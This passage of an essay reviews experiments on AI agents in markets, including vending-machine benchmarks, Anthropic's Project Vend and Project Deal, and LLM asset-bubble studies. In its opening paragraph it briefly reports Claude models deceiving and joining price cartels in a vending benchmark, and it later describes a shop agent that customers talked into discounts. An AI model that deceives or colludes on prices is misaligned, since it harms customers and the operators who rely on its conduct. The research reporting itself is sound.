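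Developers don't choose which models to keep only by how much money they make. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse in the test. The model showed no sign of the deception seen in earlier versions, though it still took part in some price cartels. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described another new Claude model as a step back toward the earlier behavior. Opus 5.5 then made less money than Opus 5. Across these models, which one developer released within a few months, neither profits nor conduct changed steadily in one direction.

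### A shop that its owner kept rescuing

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop in the company's San Francisco office, which a Claude model ran with help from people who stocked the shelves. The shop lost money in the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic reports that the model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that costs $15 online.

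Many customers tried to exploit the shop, so it is one of the few cases where an inconsistent seller faced real and persistent opponents. They talked the model into giving them discount codes and free goods. When an employee pointed out that almost all of its customers qualified for its employee discount, the model explained the mistake correctly and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

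An independent shop that kept doing this would have closed. Anthropic covered the losses and switched the model to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the model better tools and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop then rarely had a losing week. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to these procedures, which fits Manne and Zywicki's suggestion that bureaucracy can restrain employees' biases. The shop's owner made the corrections, and competition from other shops played little part.

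Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to put pressure on the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the new agent tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses, so the second agent did not add the variety that selection needs.

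Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the model to be helpful, which led it to treat customers as friends. If so, the model was a poor shopkeeper because of the same helpfulness that made it useful as an assistant. The developer had selected for helpfulness, and the shop was too small to change what the developer selected for.

### Users who don't notice a bad deal

Shopping agents may face even less pressure, because their users often can't tell how well the agents did. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had a Claude Opus 4.5 agent, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

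On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so each difference was more than 10 percent. One broken bicycle sold for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus, with the same buyer and seller.

People barely noticed the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If they had all chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time.

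The experiment measured bargaining ability, so it can't show whether Opus was more consistent than Haiku. But it is relevant to whether competition will select better agents. Someone who sees only their own deals doesn't know what another agent would have paid. A developer that ran both models thousands of times would easily find the difference, and a magazine that reviewed shopping agents might too. Selection therefore depends on somebody comparing the agents and on customers hearing the results.

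Markets can also reward sellers more for speed than for the quality of their offers. Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which customers' agents find businesses, negotiate with the businesses' agents and pay them. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash strongly favored the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. Competition in such a market would mainly select for fast sellers, and a business that spent its money on quality might disappear.

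### Bubbles among language models

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues tested 15 language models in a market where forecasts determine prices. In Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, six agents forecast the price of a share for 50 rounds, and the price in each round is

(average forecast for the next round + 3)/1.05.

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the share's value based on its dividends. If everyone forecasts 200, the price is about 193, so the shared forecast is nearly correct even though it is far above the share's value. Agents earn more the closer their forecast is to the actual price, and nothing if they miss by more than about 7. An agent that keeps forecasting 60 during a bubble therefore earns nothing, even though it is right about the share's value.

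When all six agents in a market used the same model, the price stayed at or very close to 60 for GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. Four models, including o3 and Qwen3-14B, produced a bubble in every run, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40 percent of runs, compared with five out of six markets for people. The other seven models avoided bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts. Reasoning didn't always help, as Qwen3-14B produced no bubbles with its reasoning turned off.

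Mixing six models in one market made the result unpredictable. Only two of the six produced bubbles in single-model markets, yet bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 mixed runs. Agents that had forecast a price of 60 in single-model markets started following the trend in the mixed one, rather than correcting the market as a minority of rational agents sometimes can.

Saxena and colleagues examined this by putting one other agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Flash gave up its forecast of 60, predicted what the others would do, and earned an average of 536 points a round, compared with 388 for each Qwen agent. GPT-5 Mini also switched, but more cautiously, and earned 320 points while the Qwen agents earned 406. Selection by earnings would therefore favor Gemini over Qwen and Qwen over GPT-5 Mini, even though GPT-5 Mini's forecasts had been almost perfect in a market of its own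 copies.

GPT-5 Mini was less successful than Gemini but better for the market, because it dampened price swings while Gemini made them larger. The experiment provides evidence on both outcomes and behavior, which moved in opposite directions. The result resembles Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, in which traders who recognize a bubble can profit by staying in it.

An earlier experiment, *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), had suggested that language models would calm markets. It had agents spend 30 rounds trading a share worth $14 and compared the results with 19 human markets. It tested six models, each in three markets of 20 identical copies. Prices were typically about $0.73 away from the share's value in Claude 3.5 Sonnet markets and $5.13 away in GPT-3.5 markets. The average human price was almost $21 away.

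Henning and colleagues then put four copies of each model into the same market and ran it three times. Prices stayed near $14 twice and formed a bubble once. The agents' final wealth had little to do with how accurately their own kind had priced the share:

| | Typical pricing error in a market of copies | Average final wealth in the mixed market |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | $2.39 | $690 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $1.76 | $688 |
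| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.73 | $680 |
| GPT-3.5 | $5.13 | $674 |
| GPT-4o | $0.89 | $671 |
| Grok-2 | $4.16 | $669 |

GPT-4o priced the share far more accurately than GPT-3.5 but finished slightly behind it. An agent that never traded would have ended with about $674 on average, so trading moved little money between the models. With only three mixed markets, the ranking could easily be luck. Newer models have replaced all six, but market selection is still weak when all agents trade close to the right price, because none of them loses much.

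Instructions can affect how an AI agent trades more than profit does. In a 2025 simulation, Alejandro Lopez-Lira told language models to act as value investors, momentum traders or market makers, and they kept to these roles even when the roles lost money. Such an agent behaves consistently because of its instructions, so it may start trading in the opposite way as soon as its owner changes them.

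### Looking for a utility function inside a model

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the agents what to pursue, so the agents' behavior is weak evidence of whether they have stable preferences of their own. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for such preferences by having models choose between many pairs of outcomes and working out which utilities best explained the choices. They concluded that language models have coherent value systems, and that these do more than repeat biases from their training.

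They also looked for representations of utility inside the models, so this is the only experiment here that directly addresses the claim about inner workings. But predicting a model's choices from its internal activity doesn't show that the model uses a utility function to choose. The same activity might reflect, for example, how pleasant the descriptions sound. To find out, researchers would have to change the supposed utilities inside the model and check whether its choices change as predicted, including in situations not used to find those utilities.

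A forced choice can also make preferences look more complete than they are. Suppose a model has no preference between a free holiday and a new kitchen, and picks whichever comes first in the question. If researchers ask in both orders, the model will pick each option half the time, and the researchers will assign both the same utility. Adding $50 to the holiday would test this. A model that valued the two equally should now choose the holiday, while one with incomplete preferences, like Thornley's agent, might still have no preference.

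Models' answers may also depend on how researchers ask. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that leading models' expressed preferences about cultural values were very unstable when the question format changed. Consistent answers within one format are therefore weak evidence that a model has a utility function that would guide it when it shops or trades stocks.

Even if *Utility Engineering* is right that models have consistent preferences, competition may have contributed little to them. A model could pick up such preferences from human writing, or from training that rewards it for answers people like, without losing money in a trade. To test the effect of competition, researchers could train copies of one model to earn money in two kinds of market, one with traders who try to exploit inconsistent choices and one without. They could then test both groups with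 new goods and no money at stake. If the copies from the market with exploitative traders were more consistent even then, their experience would have carried over to new goods, as List found among card traders. If they were more consistent only about the goods they had traded, competition would have corrected particular mistakes without changing their other preferences.
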